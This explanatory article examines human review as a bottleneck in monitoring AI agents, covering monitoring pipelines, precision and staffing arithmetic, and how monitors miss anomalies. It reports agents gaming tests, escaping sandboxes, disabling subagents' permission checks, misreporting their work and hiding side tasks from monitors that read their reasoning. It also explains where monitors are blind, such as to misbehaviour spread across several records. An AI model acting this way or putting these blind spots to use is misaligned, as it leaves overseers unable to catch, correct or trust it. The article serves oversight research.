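# Human review as a bottleneck in monitoring large AI models for anomalies

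## Monitoring AI models and the role of human reviewers

Companies that develop or deploy AI models monitor them in operation for anomalies, which are behaviour or internal activity that departs from what the operators expect and may indicate a fault, misuse or a wrong goal. Automated systems do most of the monitoring because the models produce far more text and take far more actions than people could review. These systems pass a small share of cases to human reviewers, who judge whether something is wrong and what to do about it. Human review becomes a bottleneck when the cases that need a person's judgment exceed review capacity, the number of cases that the available reviewers can examine properly in a given time.

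In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a company asks a coding agent, an AI model that can edit files and run commands, to repair a function so that the project's automated tests pass. The agent works on the function for an hour, then changes the value that one test expects, and all the tests pass. A second model reads the record of the run and gives it a high suspicion score, so the case goes to a human reviewer. The agent may have cheated by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the task, which is known as reward hacking. It may have misread the specification and "corrected" a test that was right. Or the test may have been out of date, and the instructions allowed the agent to fix it. The edited line looks the same in all three cases, so the reviewer has to read the instructions, the agent's reasoning before the edit, and probably the function too.

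The full record of a model's run, including its instructions, reasoning text, actions and results, is called a trajectory or transcript. A monitor is a second model that flags possible anomalies, and each case it flags is an alert. Triage means deciding which cases people review, who reviews them, how soon and how deeply. A reviewer escalates a case when she cannot settle it and hands it to the engineer who owns the code.

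### From the record to the response

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, described a monitoring system in detail in its April 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, a model its staff were using for long coding and research tasks. The system's steps are broadly the same as those of any other monitoring system.

The later steps of monitoring depend on the system keeping the record of an exchange and any flag attached to it. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a case where this failed. Between May 2025 and April 2026, a setting meant only for internal use disabled both the blocking of dangerous answers and the logging on Anthropic's human feedback platforms. About 50,000 people had access and generated some 133 million exchanges. Flagged exchanges did not go to review, and anyone looking for them later had to search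 the raw transcripts.

The next step is automated scoring, by fixed rules or by a model. *Cadence* (2026) describes a rule-based system, LivePlan, which maps a coding agent's actions onto the phases of a planned workflow and detects loops and skipped phases. Such rules are fast and precise for patterns their designers foresaw. A monitor built on a language model can look for a broader range of misbehaviour and needs less adapting for each new agent. In the test-file case, a rule could catch every edit to a test, but determining whether this edit was allowed would require reading the instructions. Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.6 as its monitor in two forms. The first read only what the agent wrote, and the second also read the prompts. The second form covered a 25% sample of action-taking exchanges from the most common agent software, 0.2% of other internal traffic with signs of tool use, and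 a further 0.02% of all traffic.

A score turns into an alert only above some threshold. Four quantities describe the effect of setting it at a given level:

- The base rate is the share of all cases that are truly anomalous.
- Recall is the share of the true anomalies that the monitor catches.
- The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it wrongly flags.
- Precision is the share of its alerts that are true anomalies.

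Suppose that 10 trajectories in 10,000 are anomalous, and that a monitor flags 8 of those 10 along with 100 of the 9,990 harmless ones. The base rate is 0.1%, recall is 80% and the false positive rate is about 1%. Precision is 8 out of 108, or roughly 7%. In general, with base rate b, recall r and false positive rate f,

precision = rb / (rb + f(1 − b)).

When anomalies are rare, most alerts are false alarms, even if the monitor seldom flags harmless cases. Lowering the alert threshold usually raises both recall and the false positive rate. Anthropic's first monitor flagged 72% of a set of synthetic reasoning texts and 1.2% of ordinary internal traffic. If nearly all of that traffic was harmless, 1.2% approximates the false positive rate. The 72% figure is a weaker guide to recall in practice because a model had been instructed to write those texts as a misaligned persona.

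Alerts then enter a queue, which Anthropic filters with a second automated stage. For the monitor that also reads prompts, this stage discards 95% of the alerts, and a summarising tool flags about 30 transcript summaries a week for a researcher. Elsewhere in the same report, Anthropic says researchers review around 50 trajectories a week by hand. The figure was still about 50 in its August report, according to rud.is' commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). This filtering can remove alerts that deserve review. When Anthropic planted five transcripts from an internal attack exercise in a day's traffic, the second stage surfaced four. In ordinary operation, the first stage flagged two incidents in which the model had inadvertently deleted large numbers of computing jobs, but neither reached a person. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the AI governance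 research organisation GovAI, therefore recommends that companies publish the share of planted attacks that reach human review and the share of those that reviewers then escalate.

After a person judges a case, someone has to act on it. Anthropic's staff report strange behaviour on an internal messaging channel and consider how much effort to put into investigating it. They may reverse the behaviour's consequences, search for similar actions, fix weaknesses in security or in the monitor, or change how later models are trained. Anthropic has not evaluated how well these investigations catch a misaligned model, and concedes they may miss subtle cases where the evidence is ambiguous.

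The company should also use the reviewer's verdict to improve the monitor. If the reviewer finds that the test edit was permitted, the company can give the monitor access to the project's rules before it scores the next one. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends sampling both flagged and unflagged cases, comparing human verdicts with the monitor's decisions, and recalibrating after any material change to the agents, their tools or the workload. Without the unflagged cases, reviewers can measure the monitor's precision but can't find what it missed.

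### Where monitors look

The most obvious place to look for anomalies is the output, meaning the answer or the finished code. In the test-file case, the output is a project whose tests all pass, which doesn't reveal the problem. According to *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026), many failures are only implicit in the final output but visible in the trajectory, such as faulty reasoning, unused tools or endless loops. Actions such as file edits, commands and network requests are harder to explain away, although whether an action is harmless or a breach can depend on the setting.

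Reasoning text often gives the reviewer the best clue to why an agent acted. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all depend on reading it and regard it as fragile, according to Diario TI's *Cómo vigilan OpenAI, Anthropic y Google DeepMind a sus propios agentes* (2026). It can also be hard to score. Anthropic's monitor, for example, sometimes failed to flag reasoning in which a model considered a misaligned action and then rejected it.

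Monitors can also examine activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system whose lowest layer is activation probes, small classifiers that look for suspicious patterns in those numbers. A model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and a further automated investigation follow before humans respond. OpenAI sets the probes to catch as many risks as possible and accepts some false alarms, as NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* explains. It also forwards a random 5% of the activity that the probes classify as harmless. Because a probe's score gives a human reviewer little to reason about, the reviewer has to go back to the trajectory to decide whether the alert is right.

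### What a reviewer needs

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes human oversight as a loop in which people monitor a system, assess the risk, decide and intervene. To monitor and assess, the overseer has to receive the relevant signs in time, notice them and interpret them correctly. To decide and intervene, she needs permission to act, the skill and willingness to do so, and an intervention that can still work. If an organisation gives people the responsibility without the means to prevent harm, the oversight creates an illusion of control.

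Reviewers need different things at each stage of the pipeline. A person who sorts the queue has little time for each case, but must know which kinds of failure would be serious and have the authority to move a case to the front. Judging a case takes longer and requires the full context and knowledge of the domain. For this stage, *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends listing the claims the reviewer must establish and attaching a test, replay or structured trace to each where one exists. An explanation counts as evidence only if it makes such a check possible. By this standard, the agent's remark that a test was outdated would not settle the case, but the written specification might do so in minutes. Whoever responds needs the power to stop the agent, withdraw its access and undo its work. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* also requires a named owner for the decision, because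 without one nobody is accountable for the verdict on an escalated case. Feedback requires working hours set aside to review cases that raised no alarm, and those hours are easy to cut when the queue is long.

### Before, during and after the action

People can enter at three points in time, and delay does different damage at each.

When an AI agent needs human approval before it acts, it has to wait for the reviewer. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) modelled a generic AI company from public documents. In their model, a person usually has to approve any command outside a permitted list, and a person ordinarily reviews an agent's code before it enters the shared codebase. A slow reviewer in this arrangement delays work but doesn't let harm through. However, the delay gives everyone a reason to approve quickly or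 lengthen the permitted list.

Live supervision means following the agent as it works and pausing or stopping it when necessary. The developers studied in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) rarely did this. They tended to give agents small, quick tasks, watch the run briefly or not at all, and rely on checking the result, which one developer said they sometimes did "more stringently than if it was a person". A monitoring system can instead watch the agent and alert a person, and the delay that matters is then the time between the first sign of trouble and the moment when someone can intervene. In September 2026 a model in training at OpenAI exploited a network misconfiguration to reach the live internet. The monitoring system flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a responder began reviewing the alert three minutes later, while the run was still going, according to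 Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. Outside frontier training, however, OpenAI's alerts reach human responders only during working hours, and such alerts are switched off for the internal traffic of its coding tool Codex, according to Diario TI.

Offline monitoring, which reviews actions after they happen, cannot prevent them. Anthropic considers it suitable for actions that people can reverse, or whose harm is small compared with the value of catching them. It would work for the edited test if the code was still awaiting release the next morning, but would be too late if the code had shipped overnight. Carlucci and colleagues include timing in their definition of loss of control, which is the inability to constrain, audit, reverse or halt AI-made changes in time to prevent serious harm. For the same reason, GovAI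 wants companies to report the lag between an attack and its detection. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* (2026) reports that Anthropic added real-time monitoring after Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests.

### Origins of the problem

The difficulty of having people monitor automated systems predates machine learning. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) examined operators in automated process plants, with examples from aircraft flight decks. Bainbridge argued that designers automate what they can and leave people with the tasks nobody could work out how to automate, including watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

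People are poorly suited both to monitoring an automated system and to taking over when it fails. Vigilance studies had found that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention on a source where little happens for more than about half an hour. An alarm system therefore has to do the watching, and Bainbridge asked who would notice when the alarms stopped working. Operators' skills fade without use, yet they have to take over when something unusual has gone wrong, which requires more skill than average. If engineers install a computer because it decides faster and on more dimensions than a person, the person cannot verify its decisions in real time and can only judge whether they look acceptable. Bainbridge's remedies included alarms on the alarms, practice on simulators, and automatic shutdown where that is cheap. She also warned that too many flashing lights confuse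 the operator, and that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training.

*The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* reviewed three technological domains and found that speed and reliability had improved but the ironies remained. The parallel with AI monitoring is close but imperfect. The checking problem carries over almost unchanged, but a plant operator may have seconds to act, whereas a reviewer of finished trajectories may have days, and a steady queue of alerts at least gives her practice.

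Two later papers brought the issue into AI research. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) posed the problem of scalable supervision, which is how to train a system towards a goal when people can evaluate its behaviour only occasionally. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks and colleagues, 2021) listed anomaly detection, in which detectors would warn human operators of unforeseen hazards, among the open problems of monitoring.

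### What "larger" can mean

A larger model is one with more parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. More parameters do not by themselves create more cases for human reviewers. They tend to make the model more expensive to run as a monitor, and they can increase the amount of internal activity for probes to search.

"Larger" can also mean more capable. A more capable agent takes on longer tasks. Anthropic's staff, for example, often used Mythos Preview for work lasting hours or a day. A single alert may therefore come with a very long trajectory, and the reviewer may need to be a specialist to tell a clever solution from a subtle cheat. In a later assessment of its cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic wrote that improving monitoring becomes harder as models advance.

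The remaining sense of "large" is scale of use, meaning more users, agents and runs. If the monitor and the mix of cases stay the same, twice the traffic brings twice the alerts, whatever the model's size. A small model with very many users can therefore produce more alerts than a review team can handle. A single agent working for days on a specialised problem can also overwhelm the team with one case that only two people in the company are able to judge.

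## How anomalies change as models and their use grow

Reviewers' work can increase as models and their use grow. More frequent anomalies give reviewers more cases, and more complex ones take longer to read. If anomalies become more ambiguous, even a careful reviewer may be unable to tell what happened. These changes need not occur together. For example, a model may misbehave less often than its predecessor but in ways that take a reviewer longer to understand.

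### Frequency

An AI agent works in steps, each of them an action or a reply. Suppose that every step has the same small probability p of being anomalous, whatever happened in the other steps. The chance that all k steps of a run are normal is (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one anomaly in the run is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If each step of a model's run independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being anomalous, the chance of at least one anomaly is about 0.5% in a run of 50 steps and 39% in a run of 5,000.

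A better-behaved model can therefore produce as many anomalous runs as the one it replaces. Suppose a developer cuts p, the chance of an anomaly at each step, from 0.0001 to 0.00001, and users respond by giving the agent work that takes 5,000 steps instead of 500. The chance that a run contains an anomaly stays at about 4.9%. If users also start three times as many runs, the number of anomalous runs triples. When kp is small, N runs of k steps each produce about Nkp anomalous runs on average. That number falls only if p falls faster than the total number of steps, Nk, grows.

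The assumptions behind this are crude. Anomalies tend to cluster, for example when an agent that is denied access tries five workarounds. Clustering leaves the expected number of anomalous steps unchanged but concentrates them in fewer runs, which helps reviewers a little. Steps also differ in how much they matter. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a run of 98 agent actions in which only two changed anything outside the agent. Long runs give agents more opportunities for errors, but errors can also make runs longer. The same paper notes that repeated failures can stretch a task of twenty operations to eighty.

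Agents can now take on very long tasks. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the evaluation organisation METR found that Claude Mythos Preview could handle tasks of "at least" 16 hours, near the limit of what METR's tests could measure. That figure is the time a skilled person would need, so it measures how demanding the task is and only loosely how many steps the agent takes.

The number of runs is also large. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that in August 2026 about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, and that they made more than a billion decisions that month. A monitor that checks actions before they take effect blocked about one decision in 47,000, or about 21,000 that month. If p is set to that rate, a run of 50 decisions has a 0.1% chance of including a block, and a run of 5,000 has a 10% chance. This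 is only an illustration, because the monitor presumably blocks some harmless decisions and misses some harmful ones.

A separate system reads the records afterwards. It flags one or two transcripts in every 1,000, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. Mint puts the number of flagged transcripts at roughly 100,000 a week. About 50 of those go to people. The agent count covers a single month, so it doesn't show growth. But the share of Anthropic's AI research and development that Claude leads, with a person supervising, rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August, so agents were probably doing far more work in August than in February.

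The system cards that developers publish when they release models include some measurements relevant to whether p is falling, and several of these have dropped steeply. Anthropic tested recent Claude models in more than 1,800 scenarios inside a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to isolate an agent from other systems. In most of the scenarios, a model could solve the task only by escaping. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21%, Sonnet 5.5 in 5.1%, Opus 5.5 in 3.3% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. The rate fell more than twelvefold in the roughly five months between the releases of Mythos 5 in June 2026 and Mythos 5.2 in November.

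An earlier generation shows a similar fall. *Section 4a*, a set of notes on the Mythos Preview system card, reports that when agents operated a graphical interface under prompts that discouraged hacking, Opus 4.6 hacked in 31.6% of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 20.6% and Mythos Preview in 3.8%. Citing the system card for Claude Fable 5, the agency Digital Applied (2026) reports that the share of dishonest summaries of coding work fell to 4.6%, from 65.2% for Sonnet 4.6. Both sources are second-hand readings of long documents.

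Broader measures have moved less. When it launched Mythos 5, Anthropic described the model's level of misaligned behaviour as low and similar to that of the earlier Opus 4.8. thezvi's *Claude Opus 5*, a commentary on that model's system card, covers the improvement reported for Opus 5, which was released in July. Mythos 5.1 was then slightly worse than Opus 5 on overall misaligned behaviour, though better than Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1. Within that overall result, Mythos 5.1 cooperated with misuse somewhat more readily than Opus 5 and more easily accepted claims of authorisation that it could not verify, but it was less likely than previous models to ignore explicit constraints or falsely claim to have finished a task. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic judged alignment risk to be very low, but higher than for earlier Sonnet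 models. This judgment concerns risk rather than the number of anomalies, but it does not fit a pattern of steady decline.

In September 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported a sharp rise in completed supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people will install. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Nobody had asked for the attacks, and their targets were outside the assignment. The whole environment was simulated, and OpenAI's cybersecurity classifiers were switched off for Astra's test, so its figure is not a rate for the product people use. Completing an attack also takes skill, so the older model may have started attacks just as often but failed to finish them.

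Anomalies may become less common as models grow more capable but more common as tasks get longer. *Hacking or Just Failing?* (Kezendirane, 2026) summarises the SpecBench benchmark, which compares coding agents' scores on tests they can see with their scores on hidden ones. The gap between the two scores was larger for smaller models and grew with task size. In another benchmark the paper summarises, 13 frontier models exploited shortcuts in between 0% and 13.9% of tasks, so models of the same generation can differ as much as successive generations do.

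The evidence that anomaly rates are falling is good for behaviours that developers have identified, built tests for and had time to train against, but much weaker for anomalies in general. Even if the rate fell twelvefold, the total number of anomalous steps would rise if agents took twenty times as many steps.

### Complexity

When a run is long, a reviewer may have to read far back from the point where trouble appears to find the cause. Wang and colleagues studied 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems, in which several AI agents divide up a task. The median fault entered 18% of the way through the run, and the median distance from the fault to the point where it became visible was 67% of the run's length. In 37 of the 88 runs where a human had already labeled the decisive mistake, the fault had entered before the labeled step.

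One of their examples, a run outside the 95, shows why the distance matters. An agent in a simulated company was told to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where some code was located. It was logged in to the company chat as an administrator, and it renamed its own account "Alex Turner" and sent the question to somebody else. For 81 more turns it reported that it was still waiting for a reply. A reviewer who opened the record near the end would see an agent waiting for a colleague who hadn't answered. To understand the failure, she would have to discover that the agent had renamed its account, and restarting the agent would not be enough to undo that change.

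Sometimes the fault doesn't appear in any agent's record. In 26 of 58 runs in one of the collections, the model provider's content filter stopped the coordinating agent, and the surrounding software then issued a final answer that no agent had written. The existing human labels blamed a different agent for most of these failures. A reviewer who sees only the agents' messages would probably do the same.

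In 72% of the study's failed runs, the record already contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. A tool that highlighted such evidence could save reviewers much of the reading. The findings are limited, though, because Claude did the annotation and had high confidence in only 38 of its records. The runs were also short by current standards, with medians of 33 and 9 steps in the two main groups. The study did not compare model generations, so it cannot show that failures are becoming more complex. The early position of the faults also suggests caution about the constant-rate model. If rare faults were equally likely at every step, their median position would be near the middle of the run. Part of the difference may be selection, since an early fault has more time to ruin a run.

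Specialist work provides more direct evidence of growing complexity. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by thezvi, reports an exercise in which teams of biologists worked with Mythos 5.2, and graders then estimated how long it would take to reproduce the results without it. The estimate was 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Checking a result usually takes less time than reproducing it, but the amount to check has grown. Anthropic also found "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment", such as citing literature that was only superficially relevant or overstating how new a small variation was, both of which a generalist reviewer would struggle to spot.

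Interacting agents also make review harder, because a reviewer may need two records to see one anomaly. In very rare cases, Anthropic's monitoring caught Mythos 5.1 launching subagents (helper agents that take over part of a job) with their permission checks disabled. A subagent's record could then look like a series of successful commands, while the parent's record would show that they succeeded because the checks were disabled.

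The problem is harder when no single record contains anything suspicious. Suppose one agent saves a temporary password in a shared folder during a routine repair, and a day later a second agent uses it to fetch data it needs. Each record may pass a monitor, and only somebody who compares them would see that the second agent had gained access nobody gave it. A set of n records contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs to compare, which is almost 500,000 for 1,000 records, and groups of three or more add to that total. Mint reports that Anthropic designed its offline monitoring partly to catch behaviour that develops gradually across several agents. The coordinated attack by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 showed that such behaviour can happen on a large scale.

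Most anomalies that developers report are still fairly simple. The workarounds that Anthropic caught in Mythos 5.1 affected fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions and served the user's task, and monitoring found no long-term strategic deception. This is weak reassurance, since a monitor that reads one record at a time would find simple anomalies more easily than ones spread across several records. There is no good measurement yet of how the mix of simple and complex anomalies is changing. The main reasons to expect more complex ones are that tasks are getting longer and that agents share systems, and the evidence for both is solid.

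### Anomalies in internal activity

A model's activations could in principle reveal a problem that its words conceal. To make them readable, researchers train a feature dictionary, which breaks each list of activations x into a sum of reusable parts:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ.

Here b is a fixed baseline, each d is a direction that researchers hope corresponds to a recognisable concept, and each f is how strongly that concept is present. Training pushes most f values to zero, so only a few features are active at a time. An operator could then check whether a feature associated with deception, for example, becomes active during an ordinary coding task.

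The dictionaries soon had too many features for people to label. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic trained a dictionary of about 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet. Roughly 65% of them were never active in the researchers' sample, which left around 12 million. Labelling those at one minute each would take one person about a century of working time, and each new model needs a new dictionary. Researchers therefore use language models to write the labels, and people check a sample of them.

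Later work moved from studying single features to tracing how they influence one another. In 2025 Anthropic did this for Claude 3.5 Haiku, using a replacement model with about 30 million features. The company reported that the method captured only part of the computation and that a person needed a few hours to understand the result, even for a prompt of a few dozen words. Reviewers could spend that long on a few important incidents, but not on every item in a queue.

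An anomaly detector avoids labels by learning only what is usual. Its designer collects activations from ordinary traffic, calculates their mean μ and covariance Σ (how the numbers vary together), and gives each new case a score

D² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ).

If the detector tracked only one number, D would be how many standard deviations that number was from its average. A high score means that the activity differs from that in the reference traffic, for whatever reason. If a customer starts submitting code in a rare programming language, the detector may raise an alert even though the model is working correctly. A growing service keeps gaining new users, languages and tools, so harmless new activity increases with use. The detector can also miss an anomaly made of familiar parts. An agent that quietly edits a test to make it pass may use much the same internal mechanisms as one that edits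 a test it has permission to change.

Paul Christiano, then at the Alignment Research Center, proposed a more ambitious version in 2022 called mechanistic anomaly detection. The aim is to flag cases where a model produces an ordinary-looking output for an unusual reason, but not cases that are new and work in the ordinary way. This would address the right problem, but it requires a way to define "the same reason", which is still an open research question. Probes trained on known examples, such as those OpenAI uses, avoid much of the problem of flagging cases only because they are new, but someone has to have foreseen the pattern.

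### Ambiguity

Some cases stay unclear even after a reviewer has read everything. *Hacking or Just Failing?* (November 2026) studies a common kind, in which an agent's score is higher than its real progress. The agent may have manipulated the score or simply made mistakes. Kezendirane, an independent researcher, built an environment in which the right answer could be computed.

The agent had to match orders against delivery records and then submit a report. It saw a score equal to the share of orders in its list that it had marked complete. The tools let it cheat by removing unfinished orders from the list or by marking an order complete without evidence. To label an episode, Kezendirane replayed the agent's actions and checked whether it had used either trick. He then repaired the final state, for example by putting the removed orders back, and calculated whether the trick had raised the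 score.

In three scripted episodes with six orders each, the agents all receive a perfect visible score after doing only half the work correctly. One agent records all six orders but makes errors in three. Another reconciles three but marks all six complete. The last reconciles three and removes the rest from the list. Its report is literally true, so a monitor that reads only the report has very little evidence that anything is wrong.

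Kezendirane then ran monitors on 60 unscripted episodes by a small agent, Llama 3.1 8B, including 14 exploit attempts and 35 honest failures. The main measure of how well a monitor separated the two was AUC, the chance that it gives a randomly chosen exploit attempt a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest failure. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect monitor would score 1. Of the honest failures, Kezendirane used only the 29 whose visible score exceeded their real progress to calculate AUC.

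| Monitor | How the prompt defines manipulation | Exploit attempts caught (of 14) | Honest failures flagged (of 35) | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | By its effect on the score | 4 | 0 | 0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | As two named actions | 13 | 20 | 0.70 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | By its effect on the score | 9 | 1 | 0.80 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | As two named actions | 6 | 1 | 0.84 |
| Two fixed rules | Not applicable | 14 | 1 | 0.98 |

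Depending on the prompt, the small monitor either missed most exploits or flagged most honest failures as exploits. The more capable monitor did better on the same inputs, so some of the apparent ambiguity came from the small monitor's limitations rather than the cases themselves. The AUC of 0.80 is imprecise because there were only 14 exploit attempts, and its 95% interval runs from 0.66 to 0.93. The two models also differ in ways other than capability, which may explain some of the gap. Neither did as well as a pair of simple rules, which worked so well because their author knew both exploit methods in advance.

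He also tested a trick not named in the rules or any prompt. The agent added easy extra orders to its list and completed them, which raised the share marked complete. Gemini flagged none of five such episodes, and none of 25 new ones in a repeat test. Although 82 of its 100 explanations in the repeat test mentioned the extra work, it did not classify this as manipulation, even when the prompt defined manipulation by its effect on the score. The small monitor, given the full record of actions, flagged all 25 and none of 25 similar but honest episodes, but every explanation included the false claim that the agent had removed required orders. A reviewer who checked the explanation against the record would find it untrue and might well dismiss a correct alert.

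These findings come from one artificial task and small agents. The labels record what the agent did and cannot separate deliberate gaming from confusion, which would matter to a company deciding whether to retrain a model or fix an unclear instruction. The experiment also varies the monitor's capability and not the agent's, so it does not test whether more capable agents behave more ambiguously. Other results that Kezendirane cites suggest that the setting matters a great deal. Advanced language models were highly effective at recognising reward hacking on contest programming problems with clear requirements, but when judges had to identify agents that wrongly claimed success in customer-service tasks, no configuration exceeded an AUC of 0.65.

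Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it may be in a test, is better evidence that ambiguity increases with newer models. Mythos 5.2 and its sister model Fable 5.2 voiced this suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model, according to Help Net Security, and Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real settings harder to predict. Good behaviour in a test is then ambiguous, because the model may behave well generally or only when it suspects a test.

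When a model recognises more scenarios as tests, its measured rate of misbehaviour can fall even if it behaves the same in situations it believes are real. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of the scenarios it takes to be real and in none that it recognises as tests. If it recognises 20% of the scenarios, testers measure a rate of 8%. If a later version recognises 60%, they measure 4%. For this to explain the whole fall in the sandbox series, from 39% to 3.1%, Mythos 5.2 would have had to recognise about 92% of the scenarios and behave well in all of those, while Mythos 5 recognised none. That seems unlikely, although awareness could account for part of the fall. Awareness could also raise the measured rate, because a model that suspects an artificial puzzle may decide that escaping from the sandbox is the intended solution.

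Reasoning text that people cannot read or trust adds to the uncertainty. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was among the most capable models it had tested at controlling the contents of its reasoning text and completing hidden side tasks undetected. Anthropic took this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. In a test from the previous system card, a monitor caught all of the sabotage when it could read the model's reasoning, but missed 9.2% when the model stopped narrating what it was doing, according to Digital Applied.

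### Unforeseen kinds of anomaly

Reviewers can prepare for anomalies they expect by writing rules, collecting examples and deciding who should handle them. If larger models acquire new abilities abruptly, those abilities can lead to anomalies that nobody has prepared for.

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models. They collected tasks on which performance stayed near chance over a range of model sizes and then rose sharply. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that the sharp rise often came from how the tasks were scored. If a task counts as solved only when all its parts are right, steady improvement on the parts looks like a sudden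 jump on the whole. On BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two measures that were all-or-nothing or otherwise discontinuous.

The same arithmetic applies to an anomaly that takes many steps. Suppose an escape from a sandbox requires 20 correct actions in a row. A model that gets each one right 80% of the time succeeds in about 1% of attempts, and one that gets each right 95% of the time succeeds in about 36%. An operator who counts only completed escapes would see this as a sudden new danger, but could have anticipated it by measuring the separate actions. The operator would have to know which actions to measure, though, and can't learn that from Schaeffer and colleagues' argument.

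In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argues for tracking models by how well they predict text, where a lower score is better. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. Recent models with transformative abilities in fields such as cybersecurity and mathematics score below 0.8. Pachocki stresses that it was not clear beforehand which abilities would appear at which score. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI development, making the same point more bluntly, and reports the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the curve may be an artefact of measurement.

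Even after the fact, people can disagree about what counts as a jump. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview described a "striking leap" in scores on many benchmarks. By November, the company's capability index looked more like a lasting change of slope than the one-time jump it had reported earlier. The distinction matters less for monitoring than the dispute suggests, because a smooth trend in general ability warns that something new is coming, but the people who write the rules still need to know what it is. In Kezendirane's experiment, the two rules caught every example of the known tricks but no examples of the unfamiliar one.

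### Comparing one model with another

The published rates can't be read as a single trend because they count different things. Anthropic reports blocked actions per decision, flags per transcript, workarounds per monitored completion and escapes per test scenario. If a run contained 1,000 independent completions, a rate of 0.01% per completion would mean an anomaly in about 9.5% of runs, even though 0.01% looks negligible beside 3.1% per scenario. Converting between the rates requires knowing how long the runs were and how the anomalies clustered.

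Detection effort changes too. The number of anomalies a company finds is roughly the number that occurred multiplied by the share its monitors and reviewers catch. If that share rises from 40% to 80% while the true number stays the same, the reported number doubles, and a company that stops looking can report no anomalies. Outsiders also report some anomalies. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a report on three events in October 2026 in which agents probed the research organisation's website during another company's alignment test. A longer public list of such incidents may reflect more misbehaviour, more testing or greater willingness to disclose.

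Safeguards and model versions also complicate the comparison. Removing a classifier may expose behaviour that the released product would block, as the UK institute's test did by design. Testers may also examine a different version of the model from the one users get. According to thezvi, METR tested an early version of the model behind Mythos 5.2 that was stronger at AI research than the released version. Once a developer has trained against a particular test, a lower score on it is weaker evidence about behaviour elsewhere.

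*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes that companies track incidents in which AI systems subvert human control, along with measures of whether oversight is keeping pace with automated research. To compare two models using these incident counts, a company would also have to publish how many actions its monitors covered and what share of planted anomalies those monitors caught. It would also need to rerun the older model under the newer model's tests and safeguards.

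## Calculating how much human review is needed

The number of reviewers a monitoring system needs depends mainly on how many cases it flags and how long each one takes to judge. Suppose a company's agents produce 1,000,000 trajectories a day, of which 100 are anomalous. The monitor has a recall of 95% and a false positive rate of 1%, both better than the figures Anthropic reported for its first monitor. A review takes 15 minutes on average, and a reviewer has six productive hours a day.

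| Quantity | Calculation | Result per day |
|---|---|---|
| True alerts | 95% of 100 | 95 |
| False alerts | 1% of 999,900 | 9,999 |
| Precision | 95 / 10,094 | 0.94% |
| Review time | 10,094 × 0.25 hours | 2,523.5 hours |
| Reviewers | 2,523.5 / 6 | about 420 |

Of the roughly 420 reviewers needed, four would handle true alerts and about 416 would spend the day on false alarms, where the agent had done nothing wrong.

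In general, take N trajectories a day, a base rate b, recall r, a false positive rate f, t hours per review and h productive hours per reviewer. Then

reviewers = N × t × [rb + f(1 − b)] / h.

The expression in square brackets is the share of trajectories that the monitor flags, and it is also the denominator of the precision formula. Its second term, f(1 − b), dominates because harmless trajectories outnumber anomalous ones by 9,999 to 1. Perfect recall would raise precision only to 0.99%. Halving the false positive rate would almost double precision and free about 208 reviewers. To reach a target precision P, the company needs

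f = r × b/(1 − b) × (1 − P)/P.

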